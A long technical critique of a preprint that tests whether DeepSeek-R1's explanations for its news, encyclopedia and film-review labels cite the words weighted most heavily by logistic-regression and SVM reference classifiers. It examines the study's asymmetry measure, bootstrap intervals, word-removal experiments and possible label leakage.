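Combining the two gaps partly corrects for differences in length. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 wrote more when it was wrong, and the extra words raised both kinds of coverage by 0.10. Δsupport would fall to 0.05 and Δcontra to −0.20, but Δ* would still be 0.25. Δcontra alone would exaggerate the shift toward contradicting evidence, because part of the gap comes from the extra text. The correction fails if longer explanations raise both kinds of coverage by the same percentage rather than the same amount. If coverage of 0.60 and 0.20 rose by 20 percent in explanations of wrong predictions, to 0.72 and 0.24, Δ* would be −0.08 even though the emphasis had not changed.

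### The logistic regression results

With logistic regression as the reference and five features per text, Patil found these gaps:

| Collection | Matching | Δsupport | Δcontra | Δ* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | Token | 0.213 | −0.090 | 0.304 (0.201 to 0.409) |
| WikiOntology | Exact | 0.218 | −0.089 | 0.308 (0.203 to 0.414) |
| AG News | Token | 0.062 | −0.092 | 0.154 (0.133 to 0.175) |
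| AG News | Exact | 0.058 | −0.095 | 0.153 (0.132 to 0.174) |
| IMDB | Token | 0.031 | −0.016 | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.062) |
| IMDB | Exact | 0.118 | −0.044 | 0.163 (0.145 to 0.180) |

Every Δsupport is positive and every Δcontra is negative. The revision repeats the test with a linear SVM, which also gives positive asymmetries.

Mentioning one more word from a set of five features raises coverage by 0.2, so on WikiOntology, explanations of correct predictions mention about one more supporting feature on average than explanations of incorrect ones. The difference is about a third of a feature on AG News and about a sixth on IMDB with token matching. We can be quite certain of gaps this small when averaging over thousands of texts, but they are almost useless for telling whether a particular explanation accompanies a correct label.

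Patil's program computes the intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples the texts, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the gaps. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval, which measures how much the result depends on which texts were sampled. It doesn't cover the choice of matching rule, which on IMDB changes Δ* from 0.047 to 0.163, or the possibility that DeepSeek-R1 would give a different label or explanation if asked again.

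The first version of the preprint also gives p-values with the intervals, and many of them are about 0.99. An ordinary p-value that high would mean almost no evidence of a difference. But the interval for supporting coverage on WikiOntology runs from 0.143 to 0.280, which puts the estimate about six standard errors from zero. The values near 0.99 therefore can't be ordinary p-values, and the intervals are the better guide.

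The interval for Δ* on WikiOntology is about five times as wide as the one for AG News, which is surprising because WikiOntology is by far the largest collection. A rough calculation suggests that the reason is a small number of incorrect predictions. Coverage lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation can't be much above 0.5, and the standard error of Δsupport on WikiOntology is about 0.035. If most of the 70,000 predictions were correct, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the incorrect ones, and there can be at most about (0.5/0.035)² ≈ 200 of them. Either DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on fewer than 0.3 percent of the entries, or the comparison used far fewer than 70,000. In both cases, the largest asymmetry in the study depends on a few hundred mistakes at most.

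Patil attributes the differences between collections to the tasks. Topics have distinctive vocabulary, so an explanation of a topic label can easily mention the same words that the classifier uses. Sentiment is spread over many expressions, so an explanation may mention different ones from those the classifier uses. This is plausible, but text length could produce the same pattern. A film review is usually much longer than a news item and contains many more words that could be mentioned, so a short explanation is less likely to include any particular five. If coverage is low for both correct and incorrect predictions, the gaps between them can't be large. Comparing short reviews with long ones would help to separate the effect of length from that of the task.

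Patil doesn't claim to have measured faithfulness, but he does conclude that the content of the explanations follows predictive evidence in the text and is not purely an unconstrained story made up afterwards. Whether the numbers support even that conclusion depends on what he counted as supporting.

### Supporting which label?

Patil could have scored the features against any of three labels for each text: the true one, DeepSeek-R1's or the logistic regression's. The choice can matter only when these labels differ. Δ* compares DeepSeek-R1's correct predictions with its incorrect ones, and for every incorrect prediction, DeepSeek-R1's label differs from the true one.

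The preprint is inconsistent about which label the features support or contradict. Its abstract divides them "relative to the predicted label", which most naturally means DeepSeek-R1's prediction. Elsewhere, the preprint refers to the classifier's predicted class. The discussion of incorrect predictions describes explanations citing cues that "oppose the true label under the reference classifier".

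Suppose a news item reports that a software company's shares fell after a profit warning. The true label is Business, and the logistic regression gets it right. DeepSeek-R1 answers Sci/Tech and explains that the item is about a software company. With invented contributions, the reference might look like this:

| Feature | Contribution to Business | Contribution to Sci/Tech | In the explanation? |
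|---|---|---|---|
| software | −0.6 | +0.9 | Yes |
| shares | +0.8 | −0.3 | No |
| profit | +0.7 | −0.4 | No |

If the label is Business, "software" is a contradicting feature. The explanation mentions neither of the two supporting features, so its supporting coverage is 0 and its contradicting coverage is 1. If the label is Sci/Tech, "software" is the only supporting feature, so supporting coverage is 1 and contradicting coverage is 0. The scores are reversed even though the text, the explanation and the classifier are the same in both cases.

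The choice also changes what the finding means. Take a film review that DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels positive. If the features are scored against DeepSeek-R1's label, the contradicting ones are words such as "dull", which point to the correct answer. High contradicting coverage would then mean that explanations of wrong labels tend to cite evidence against those labels. If the features are scored against the true label, the contradicting ones are words such as "great", and high coverage would mean that the explanations tend to cite evidence for the wrong label. Patil gives the second interpretation, writing that explanations of wrong predictions cite misleading cues. On a two-label task such as IMDB, this is correct only if he did not score the features against DeepSeek-R1's label.

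### An asymmetry that follows from the definition

Scoring the features against the true label would produce an asymmetry even if DeepSeek-R1's explanations had nothing to do with how it chose its labels.

Imagine a text generator that receives a review and a finished label and writes a justification. It doesn't know whether the label is correct or where it came from. It mentions half of the words that favour the label it was given and 30 percent of the words that go against it. This is about the least one would expect from a coherent justification. With two possible labels, its average coverage would be:

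| Features scored against | Coverage | Correct labels | Incorrect labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | Supporting | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| True label | Contradicting | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| The label it was given | Supporting | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The label it was given | Contradicting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The generator has a Δ* of 0.4 when scored against the true label, larger than any value in Patil's logistic regression results, but a Δ* of zero when scored against the label it was given. The generator behaves the same way in all cases, but when its label is wrong, the words that favour that label are by definition words against the true one.

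If the generator mentions a fraction a of the words that support its label and a fraction b of the words that count against it, scoring against the true label gives Δ* = 2(a − b), which measures how strongly explanations favour their own label. Δ* is zero if the generator picks words at random, so a positive value shows that the explanations fit their labels and that the reference uses some of the same words. But it can't show that explanations change when predictions are wrong, because in this example they don't.

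If Patil scored the features against the logistic regression's own prediction, the result is similar but weaker. The size then depends on how often the two models agree. Let p be the share of DeepSeek-R1's correct predictions on which the logistic regression gives the same label, and q the same share for its incorrect predictions. When the models agree, the generator's supporting coverage is a, and when they disagree it is b. So

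Δsupport = [pa + (1 − p)b] − [qa + (1 − q)b] = (a − b)(p − q)

With two labels, Δcontra is the same number with a minus sign, so Δ* = 2(a − b)(p − q). Suppose the logistic regression agrees with 90 percent of DeepSeek-R1's correct predictions (p = 0.9) and 40 percent of its incorrect ones (q = 0.4). If a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, then Δ* = 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, which is in the range of Patil's results for news and reviews. Any reasonably accurate reference will agree with DeepSeek-R1 more often when DeepSeek-R1 is right, so we should expect a positive asymmetry before looking at any explanations.

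With more than two labels, a word that counts against the logistic regression's label may favour a third label instead of DeepSeek-R1's, which would shrink the contradicting gap. On WikiOntology the contradicting gap is less than half the supporting gap, but on AG News, which also has more than two labels, it is larger. So we can't tell from the published gaps which label Patil used.

This argument also weakens the claim that the explanations are more than stories made up afterwards, because the generator in the example only generates justifications after the fact and still produces the pattern.

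### Mixed evidence in hard texts

The abstract's wording may be the accurate one, in which case the features are scored against DeepSeek-R1's label. The generator's asymmetry then disappears, and a positive Δ* needs a different explanation. DeepSeek-R1 may explain its wrong labels differently from its correct ones, or the texts it mislabels may contain different evidence.

Consider two reviews that DeepSeek-R1 labels positive. The first is clearly positive. The second has strong words on both sides, and its true label might be either. Suppose every explanation follows the same simple rule, which is to mention all the strongly positive or negative words in the review. The reference supplies five features on each side:

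| | Clear review | Mixed review |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting features | superb, loved, great, cast, music | great, fun, cast, music, scene |
| Contradicting features | script, minutes, plot, budget, maybe | dull, waste, script, minutes, plot |
| Words the explanation mentions | superb, loved, great | great, fun, dull, waste |
| Supporting coverage | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Contradicting coverage | 0 | 2/5 |

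The clear review has hardly any evidence against the positive label, so its contradicting set consists of weak words that explanations are unlikely to mention. The mixed review's set includes "dull" and "waste", which an explanation of a positive label might well mention as faults the reviewer forgives.

Now suppose half the reviews are clear and half are mixed, and that DeepSeek-R1 labels every clear review correctly but gets one in five of the mixed ones wrong. Five in nine of its correct predictions are then for clear reviews and four in nine are for mixed ones. Correct predictions therefore have an average supporting coverage of 0.51 and an average contradicting coverage of 0.18. All the incorrect predictions are for mixed reviews, so both their averages are 0.40. This gives Δsupport = 0.11, Δcontra = −0.22 and Δ* = 0.33. The asymmetry appears even though the rule for writing explanations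 stays the same, because hard reviews are more likely to have evidence on both sides and more likely to get a wrong label.

A positive Δ* scored against DeepSeek-R1's label could therefore occur even if the explanations accurately describe the evidence in each text, and even if they are faithful. It could also occur if the explanations become less coherent when the model is wrong. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing correct and incorrect predictions on texts where the evidence is equally mixed according to the reference classifier.

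The three ways of scoring also differ in what they would be useful for. Scoring the features against DeepSeek-R1's label lets anyone with a trained reference calculate an explanation's contradicting coverage without knowing the correct answer. High coverage might then indicate that the label is wrong. Scoring against the true label requires knowing the answer, and anyone who knows it can already check DeepSeek-R1's label. Scoring against the logistic regression's label doesn't require the answer, but much of what it detects is disagreement between the two models, which one can see by comparing their labels.

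Patil's scoring code or one unambiguous sentence in the method section would show which label he used. For IMDB, four averages would be enough to calculate the result both ways. Because IMDB has only two labels, switching from the true label to DeepSeek-R1's doesn't change the scores for correct predictions, and it swaps supporting and contradicting coverage for incorrect ones.

Suppose the invented averages from the start of this section were scored against the true label. Incorrect predictions had a supporting coverage of 0.45 and a contradicting coverage of 0.30. Swapping these two values makes Δsupport 0.30 and Δcontra −0.25, which raises Δ* from 0.25 to 0.55. In general, the two versions of Δ* add up to twice the difference between supporting and contradicting coverage on correct predictions. If that difference is positive, at least one version has to be positive, but the other can be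 zero or negative.

### GoEmotions and the two versions of the preprint

The first version of the preprint included a fourth collection, GoEmotions, in which the labels are fine-grained emotions. The results there were much weaker:

| Matching | Δsupport | Δcontra | Δ* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.014 (−0.034 to 0.059) |
| Exact | 0.067 | 0.020 | 0.047 (−0.004 to 0.098) |

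Δcontra is positive in both rows, so explanations of correct predictions mentioned slightly more contradicting features than explanations of incorrect ones. Patil found the opposite on the other three collections, although the differences here are small enough to be due to chance. Only the interval for supporting coverage with exact matching excludes zero (0.028 to 0.106).

The first version also used a third matching rule based on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one word into another. This rule accepts near matches such as "disappointed" for "disappointing". With it, contradicting coverage was again slightly higher for correct predictions, and Δ* comes to about −0.03.

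Edit distance is a risky way to match emotion words. "Happy" and "unhappy" differ by only two letters and "mad" and "sad" by one, while "furious" and "angry" share almost no letters. In the first version, Patil took the higher coverage under edit distance as a sign that explanations often contain close variants and paraphrases of the classifier's features. Some of the extra matches surely are variants, but a looser rule can only add matches, so coverage would have risen whatever the explanations contained. Patil noted that edit distance can't fully capture meaning, citing antonyms and idioms. The revision reports only token and exact matching.

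Patil attributed the weak result on GoEmotions to the difficulty of the task, since subtle feelings don't fit neatly into separate categories and both DeepSeek-R1 and the logistic regression struggled with the ambiguity. This seems reasonable and agrees with the formula above. If the logistic regression is often wrong, it will disagree with many of DeepSeek-R1's correct predictions. Then p is not much larger than q, and an asymmetry scored against the reference's label shrinks towards zero even if the explanations are as good as on other tasks. A reference that performs poorly may also have unreliable coefficients, which would make the split between supporting and contradicting features less accurate whichever label he used.

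The GoEmotions results don't rule out an asymmetry for emotions. With token matching, the interval reaches 0.059, so it includes the 0.047 that Patil found for IMDB, the smallest effect he counts as positive.

The revision drops GoEmotions, adds the SVM and the other two values of k, and makes stronger claims about consistency. The first version concluded that the asymmetry varied in strength by task and was weakest for emotions. The revision describes a pattern that holds across datasets, reference models and values of k, with a positive Δ* in every configuration. This is true of the three remaining collections, but the first version had already found the asymmetry on those three. Readers of the revision alone would not learn that the one collection without a clear effect is missing. Dropping it may be justified, since a reference that can hardly do the task is a poor standard for judging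 explanations, but then the claim should be limited to tasks that a linear classifier handles well.

The revision is more careful in other ways. The first version presented the comparison as evaluating how complete and faithful the explanations were, and its conclusion called alignment a robust diagnostic of explanation quality. The revision separates alignment from faithfulness and lists the external reference among its limitations. It also acknowledges that TF-IDF classifiers can't capture how words combine, which a language model may well use.

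### Later models and comparisons with the model's own behaviour

Patil's results describe one language model from January 2025. Nobody appears to have published a replication testing whether newer models have the same asymmetry.

Two other studies from late 2025 address a related question about financial tables. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares the features that language models say they used with the models' own SHAP values, which are evidence about the model being explained. The study tests Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-7B on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences. It measures agreement with and without a request for an explanation in the prompt, which is useful because asking a model to explain itself might change how it reaches its answer. Patil can't detect such a change, because the study's single prompt always asks for both an answer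 and an explanation.

The three models were poor at these tasks. The study reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the three tasks, Gemma scored 0.637, Qwen 0.551 and Llama 0.526, and on licences both Qwen and Llama did worse than guessing. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it makes it risky to extend the findings to models that are good at their task, such as a large model labelling news.

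*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) adds a conventional model to the comparison. It calculates SHAP values both for language models that estimate credit risk and for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Unlike a study such as Patil's, it can test separately whether a language model's explanation matches the features that affect its own output and whether those features also affect the output of a conventional model trained on the same task. If an explanation cites income but LightGBM relies mostly on debt, the language model's SHAP values can help show whether income affected its output.

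The same design would help with the news item about the software company. If removing "software" from the item moved DeepSeek-R1 from Sci/Tech to Business, that would be evidence that the explanation was faithful, even though the word counts against the true label in the logistic regression. But estimating SHAP values requires running the model many times with different features missing or replaced. This is manageable for a loan application with a few columns, but harder for film reviews, which can have hundreds of words each, and Patil's collection has 25,000 reviews.

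## Replacing logistic regression with a linear SVM: what changed and what did not

Patil's revision repeats the comparison with a linear SVM as the reference. The texts, DeepSeek-R1's labels and its explanations stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the words the new reference selects and the signs it gives them. If the asymmetry were peculiar to logistic regression, it should weaken or disappear. Instead, Δ* rose on all three collections (five features per text, token matching):

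| Collection | Logistic regression | Linear SVM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 0.304 | 0.327 | +8% |
| AG News | 0.155 | 0.266 | +72% |
| IMDB | 0.133 | 0.187 | +41% |

The positive sign therefore doesn't depend on the logistic loss, but it may still come from how Patil signs the features. In the revision's most detailed description, the signs depend on the reference's own predicted class. On a two-label task, that alone can produce supporting and contradicting gaps of equal size and opposite sign. On IMDB with logistic regression, the gaps are 0.065 and −0.069. Switching to an SVM can't rule this out, because the SVM is about as accurate as logistic regression and the same arithmetic applies.

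Patil writes that the two references produce "nearly identical qualitative patterns", which is true of the signs but not of the sizes. On AG News, replacing logistic regression with the SVM roughly doubled the supporting gap, from 0.062 to 0.129, and moved the contradicting gap from −0.092 to −0.136. The 95 percent interval for Δ* runs from 0.133 to 0.175 with logistic regression and from 0.243 to 0.287 with the SVM. Both references scored the same texts, so the choice of texts can't explain the difference.

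A more accurate reference would produce a larger asymmetry, but the SVM probably wasn't much more accurate. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025), in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, tested both methods on AG News with TF-IDF features. The linear SVM had a macro-F1 of 91.8 and logistic regression 91.5. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, and it is close to accuracy here because the classes are equally common.

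Another possible cause is the penalty on large weights. Both methods control it with a setting, C, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty. Cunha and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 1 for logistic regression and from 0.125 to 8,192 for the SVM. Scikit-learn sets C to 1 by default for both methods, but the same C doesn't have the same effect in each. If Patil kept the defaults, he changed the effective strength of the penalty along with the loss, and the penalty affects which words are in the top five. Running logistic regression with several values of C would show how much of the 72 percent comes from the penalty.

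The IMDB figure also changed between versions of the preprint. With logistic regression and token matching, Δ* was 0.047 in the first version and is 0.133 in the revision. With exact matching, Δ* only rose from 0.163 to 0.166, but the supporting gap fell from 0.118 to 0.084 and the contradicting gap nearly doubled, from −0.044 to −0.082. A new token-matching rule couldn't change the exact-matching gaps, so something in how the features are selected or signed must have changed too. The revision changed the token-matching result more than the switch to an SVM did.

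### Topics against sentiment

The results only partly support Patil's view that explanations align more closely on WikiOntology and AG News than on IMDB because topics have distinctive vocabulary. WikiOntology has the largest asymmetry with either reference classifier, but for AG News the claim depends heavily on using the SVM as the reference.

With logistic regression, the supporting gap is about the same on AG News (0.062) and IMDB (0.065), with nearly identical intervals. It should be larger on AG News if distinctive vocabulary makes it easier for explanations of correct labels to cite the reference's words. AG News has a slightly higher Δ* (0.155 against 0.133) because of the contradicting gap. With exact matching, IMDB has the higher Δ* (0.166 against 0.153).

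With the SVM and token matching, AG News scores 0.266 and the film reviews score 0.187. Whether explanations align much better for news than for film reviews therefore depends on the reference classifier, and only WikiOntology keeps its lead in both columns.

### Three, five or seven features

Patil also varied k, the number of features he took from each text, to check whether the result depends on using five. His table of results by k doesn't list the reference classifier for each row, but it can be identified from the values at k = 5, which match those for logistic regression on WikiOntology and IMDB and those for the SVM on AG News. The table below gives Δ* with token matching.

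| Collection | Matching reference | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | Logistic regression | 0.345 | 0.304 | 0.291 |
| AG News | Linear SVM | 0.288 | 0.265 | 0.246 |
| IMDB | Logistic regression | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.111 |

If each row uses one reference throughout, values within a row can be compared, and they show that the cut-off of five didn't create the asymmetry. Comparing different rows is unreliable because their references may differ. The asymmetry for AG News is 17 percent larger than for IMDB when both use logistic regression and 42 percent larger when both use the SVM, not twice as large as the table suggests at k = 5. The table also tests depth for only three of the six pairs of collection and reference, so it can't show that other results, such as those with the SVM on IMDB, are stable.

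The three values of k are not three independent tests, because the top three words are also in the top five and the top seven. We can estimate what the extra words contribute. If every text has at least seven features on each side, coverage at k = 7 is a weighted average of coverage for the top three and for the next four. The asymmetry for those four alone is then

(7 × Δ* at k = 7 − 3 × Δ* at k = 3) / 4

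For IMDB, this gives (0.777 − 0.504)/4 ≈ 0.07, less than half the 0.168 for the top three. The same calculation gives about 0.21 for AG News and 0.25 for WikiOntology, roughly three quarters of their values at k = 3. Short news items may not always have seven features on each side, so the estimate is most reliable for film reviews.

Patil attributes the decline on IMDB to more diffuse signals of sentiment. But if the evidence were spread evenly over many words, the fourth to seventh words should be nearly as informative as the first three, and the decline should be slow. A steep decline fits better with explanations that pick out a few very strong words, such as "superb" or "waste", and give the rest roughly equal weight.

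### What the bootstrap covers

Patil's bootstrap resamples the texts but keeps the same trained reference throughout. Training the reference on a different sample of labelled texts would change its coefficients somewhat, and words near the cut-off would move in and out of the top five. The intervals leave out this uncertainty, so they are probably too narrow for conclusions about logistic regression in general.

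The omission could matter because, on AG News, switching to the SVM moved the estimate by 0.11, while the interval with logistic regression extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. Retraining the same kind of classifier on new data should move the estimate by less than 0.11, but the published intervals don't show how large that change would be.

Measuring it would take little computation. It would mean resampling the training texts, retraining the reference, selecting the features again and recalculating Δ*, perhaps a hundred times. Cunha and colleagues needed 163 seconds to train and test an SVM on AG News with an ordinary desktop processor, and 407 seconds for logistic regression. At those speeds, a hundred rounds would take about five hours for the SVM and eleven for logistic regression, with no further calls to DeepSeek-R1.

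For WikiOntology, by contrast, the published intervals are too wide. Their width implies at most about 200 errors, but DeepSeek-R1 was right on 96.9 percent of the 70,000 entries, which leaves about 2,200 errors. With that many, the interval for the supporting gap should be no wider than about ±0.02, but it is ±0.07.

The comparison, or at least the bootstrap, must therefore have used a small part of the collection. If coverage varied only as much as it seems to on AG News, with a standard deviation of about 0.24, the number of errors would be closer to 50, as expected in a random sample of about 1,500 entries. The asymmetry on WikiOntology is still clearly positive, with a lower limit of 0.20.

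### Removing words from news items

The checks so far vary the measurement. Patil also tested whether the reference classifier's top words affect DeepSeek-R1's labels. For each AG News item, Patil removed the top supporting words, the top contradicting words or a random set, then asked DeepSeek-R1 to label the item again.

| Words removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.847 |
| Supporting | 0.8475 |
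| Random | 0.8537 |
| Contradicting | 0.8768 |

Patil compares the other two conditions with random removal, a sensible control because any deletion damages the text. He concludes that removing the supporting words slightly reduces accuracy, and that the contradicting words give the model conflicting evidence, since accuracy improves without them.

Each news item appears in every condition, so McNemar's test is the right one for the differences. Sada, Mishin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs or Naive Bayes?*, use it in the same way to compare classifiers on shared texts. The test ignores all items that DeepSeek-R1 got right in both conditions or wrong in both. If the two kinds of removal were equally harmful, each remaining item would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. With b items on one side and c on the other, the statistic is

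χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

| Comparison | Right only in the first | Right only in the second | χ² | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vs. supporting removed | 276 | 230 | 4.2 | 0.04 |
| Contradicting vs. random removed | 270 | 98 | 80.4 | below 10⁻¹⁸ |

The first result is weak. A p-value of 0.04 passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but not after correcting for two comparisons. The difference is 46 items out of 7,458. Removing the supporting words did no harm compared with leaving the texts unaltered.

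This is awkward for the study, because explanations of correct labels are supposed to cite supporting words, and the test provides little evidence that these particular words determined the label. But it doesn't prove that DeepSeek-R1 ignored them. A report on a baseball game is still obviously about sport after someone deletes "baseball", "inning" and "pitcher", because the team names and the score remain.

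*Remove and retrain*, a stricter form of the test, deletes the supposedly important features and trains a new model on what is left. Retraining is meant to separate the loss of information from the effect of giving the model unfamiliar, damaged inputs. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), removing the features that a faithful attribution identifies as important should reduce accuracy substantially more than removing random ones. Patil didn't retrain DeepSeek-R1, so this standard doesn't strictly apply, but a drop of 0.6 percentage points would hardly meet it.

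It's also odd that random removal raised accuracy by 0.7 points over the unaltered texts, or about 50 items. If the two runs disagreed on some 500 items, as the random and supporting runs did, a net gain of 50 would be just over two standard errors. That could be luck, or the runs could have differed in something besides the missing words, such as the prompt. Random variation is a less likely cause because decoding at temperature 0 always takes the most probable next word.

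The second result in the table is too strong to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's labels depend much more on the contradicting words than on random ones. It is harder to tell whether those words had been misleading DeepSeek-R1, because the reference classifier that chose them may have been more accurate than DeepSeek-R1.

### How the reference's answer can leak into the text

Deleting the words that count against the reference's label pushes DeepSeek-R1 towards that label, whether or not it is correct. In the earlier news item about the software company, the reference correctly chooses Business and DeepSeek-R1 chooses Sci/Tech. The word that counts against Business is "software". Once Patil deletes it, the item reads more like business news, and DeepSeek-R1 may change its answer to Business. If the reference had wrongly chosen Sci/Tech, Patil would have deleted "shares" and "profit" instead,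 which would have pushed DeepSeek-R1 towards the wrong label.

Whether accuracy rises therefore depends on which of the two models is right more often. Suppose that removing the contradicting words makes DeepSeek-R1 adopt the reference's label in a fraction m of the cases where they disagree. It gains when only the reference was right and loses when only DeepSeek-R1 was right. Items that both models had right or both had wrong don't affect the total, so

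change in accuracy = m × (reference's accuracy − DeepSeek-R1's accuracy)

For example, take 1,000 news items, with invented numbers close to those of the study:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 right | 810 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 wrong | 110 | 40 |

DeepSeek-R1 starts with 850 correct answers and the reference has 920. If m is one third, DeepSeek-R1 gains about 37 correct answers and loses about 13. Its accuracy rises 2.3 points, from 85.0 to 87.3 percent, which is the same as the difference between removing random words and removing contradicting words in Patil's test.

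This explanation requires a reference that beats DeepSeek-R1, and published results suggest that Patil's did. In *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built the AG News collection and trained logistic regression on TF-IDF features from its 120,000 training items. Accuracy was 89.6 percent with single words and 92.4 percent with sequences of up to five words. Patil's features, single words and pairs, fall between these two sets. Cunha and colleagues reported similar scores of 91.5 and 91.8, and all four results are well above DeepSeek-R1's 84.7 percent.

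A linear classifier needs enough labelled texts to reach that accuracy. Sada and colleagues reached 88.4 percent with logistic regression trained on 10,000 items. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), TF-IDF with logistic regression reached only 80.0 percent on AG News, while a language model given no training examples reached 89.7 percent. With a reference classifier that weak, the formula predicts that removing the contradicting words would lower the language model's accuracy.

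Newer or larger language models wouldn't necessarily change this result. Sada and colleagues tested five models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on AG News without training examples. The models scored between 83.2 and 89.0 percent, and the smallest did best. They probably lack the collection's own conventions, such as whether a software company's profit warning belongs under Business or Sci/Tech. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 95.6 percent after Cunha and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled AG News items.

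Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe the general mechanism, in which an explanation that keeps only the features favouring one class omits the evidence for the others and makes that class look likelier than it is. In their example, a patient has a 55 percent chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note includes the phrase "denies chest pain". If the explanation omits "denies", the chance may seem to be 80 percent. They prove that when features are selected using the true label, those features can predict the label better than the complete input does.

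They also prove that this can't happen on average when the choice depends only on the input. Patil's reference uses only the text to make a prediction, but the proof doesn't rule out a leak here, because it compares the selected features with the best possible prediction from the complete input, and DeepSeek-R1's predictions fall short of that. The reference was trained on tens of thousands of correct labels, and its choice of which words to delete reveals some of what it learned.

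Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a related leak in tests on images. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and the test blanks out the object, a classifier retrained on such pictures can infer the answer from the position of the blank area. This leak requires retraining because the classifier has to learn what the blank areas mean. DeepSeek-R1 can be influenced by a news item that is missing its opposing words, even without such training.

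IMDB would be a good place to test this account. DeepSeek-R1 classified 96.5 percent of the film reviews correctly, while *A Comparative Study on TF-IDF feature Weighting Method and its Analysis* (2023) reports 90.5 percent for logistic regression and 88.5 percent for an SVM on IMDB, using counts of words and word sequences. If m is again one third, removing the words that contradict the reference's label should lower DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about two points. If accuracy also rose on IMDB, that would make Patil's interpretation that contradicting words confuse the model look much stronger.

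Patil could prevent the leak by signing the words relative to DeepSeek-R1's original label and counting how often the label changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. If the reference's words matter to DeepSeek-R1, deleting the ones that support its label should change that label more often than deleting random words. This would still test only the words, not the explanations. To test the explanations as well, he would have to delete the words that an explanation cites and compare the effect with that of deleting equally predictive words it leaves out.

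## Why agreement between references that share features is weak evidence

Patil argues that the SVM result strengthens the view that explanations align with "robust lexical signals in the data", because the two classifiers agree despite having different training objectives. Both use the same TF-IDF features.

This is partly right, since the SVM result makes it unlikely that the logistic loss alone produced the asymmetry. But switching references tests only the effect of what changed between them. Patil changed the loss and perhaps the strength of the penalty. He kept the training texts and their labels, the preprocessing, the words and word pairs, the TF-IDF values, the method for assigning signs to features, the matching rules and DeepSeek-R1's explanations. An error in any of these affects both sets of results.

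Patil deliberately trained both classifiers on the same collections that he used to evaluate DeepSeek-R1, because a word that signals praise in one collection may be neutral or rare in another. That is sensible, but both classifiers therefore also learn each collection's accidental patterns. For example, if most of the training reviews for one actor's films happen to be negative, both will give his name a negative coefficient.

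### The same texts with different weights

Logistic regression and the linear SVM are more alike than their names suggest. With the usual penalty on squared weights, each looks for the coefficients w that minimise

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses on all training texts)

where ‖w‖ is the length of the coefficient vector. The loss on text i depends only on its margin, mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), which is the product ys from the earlier loss table. At the minimum, the slope of the whole expression is zero, and rearranging that condition gives

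w = C × (a₁y₁x₁ + a₂y₂x₂ + …)

So each classifier's coefficient vector is a weighted sum of the same training texts, with positive texts added and negative ones subtracted. The loss determines only the pull aᵢ of each text:

| Margin of the text | Pull in logistic regression, 1/(1 + eᵐ) | Pull in the SVM |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | between 0 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 |

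Coverage depends on which features have the largest contributions and on their signs. Multiplying every coefficient by ten changes neither, so two references whose coefficients differ only by a positive scale factor give identical coverage scores.

When the penalty is very strong, the coefficient vectors of logistic regression and the SVM point in almost the same direction. All coefficients are close to zero, and so are the margins if the classes are equally common. Logistic regression then gives every text a pull of about 0.5, and the SVM gives every text a pull of 1. In both models, a word's coefficient is therefore proportional to its total TF-IDF value in positive texts minus its total in negative texts.

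The directions can also converge when the penalty is very weak, if the training texts are linearly separable (some set of coefficients puts every text on the correct side of the boundary). Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, for such data, logistic regression and the SVM approach the same direction as the penalty shrinks towards zero. This direction, the maximum-margin solution, makes the smallest margin as large as possible for coefficients of a given length.

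An invented example shows why. Take three training texts and two candidate directions of length 1. Direction A gives all three texts a margin of 0.5. Direction B gives margins of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Stretching a direction multiplies its margins by the same factor, and the total losses become:

| Length of w | Logistic loss, A | Logistic loss, B | Hinge loss, A | Hinge loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
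| 1 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0 | 0 |

At length 1, B has the lower loss by both measures because it does well on two texts out of three. At length 2, A's hinge loss reaches zero and is lower than B's, but B still has the lower logistic loss. At length 10, almost all of B's logistic loss comes from its worst text, so logistic regression selects A. Both hinge losses are zero by then, but B's reaches zero only at length 3.3, so A has the smaller penalty. The two methods can therefore select different words at moderate penalties, but they agree at both extremes.

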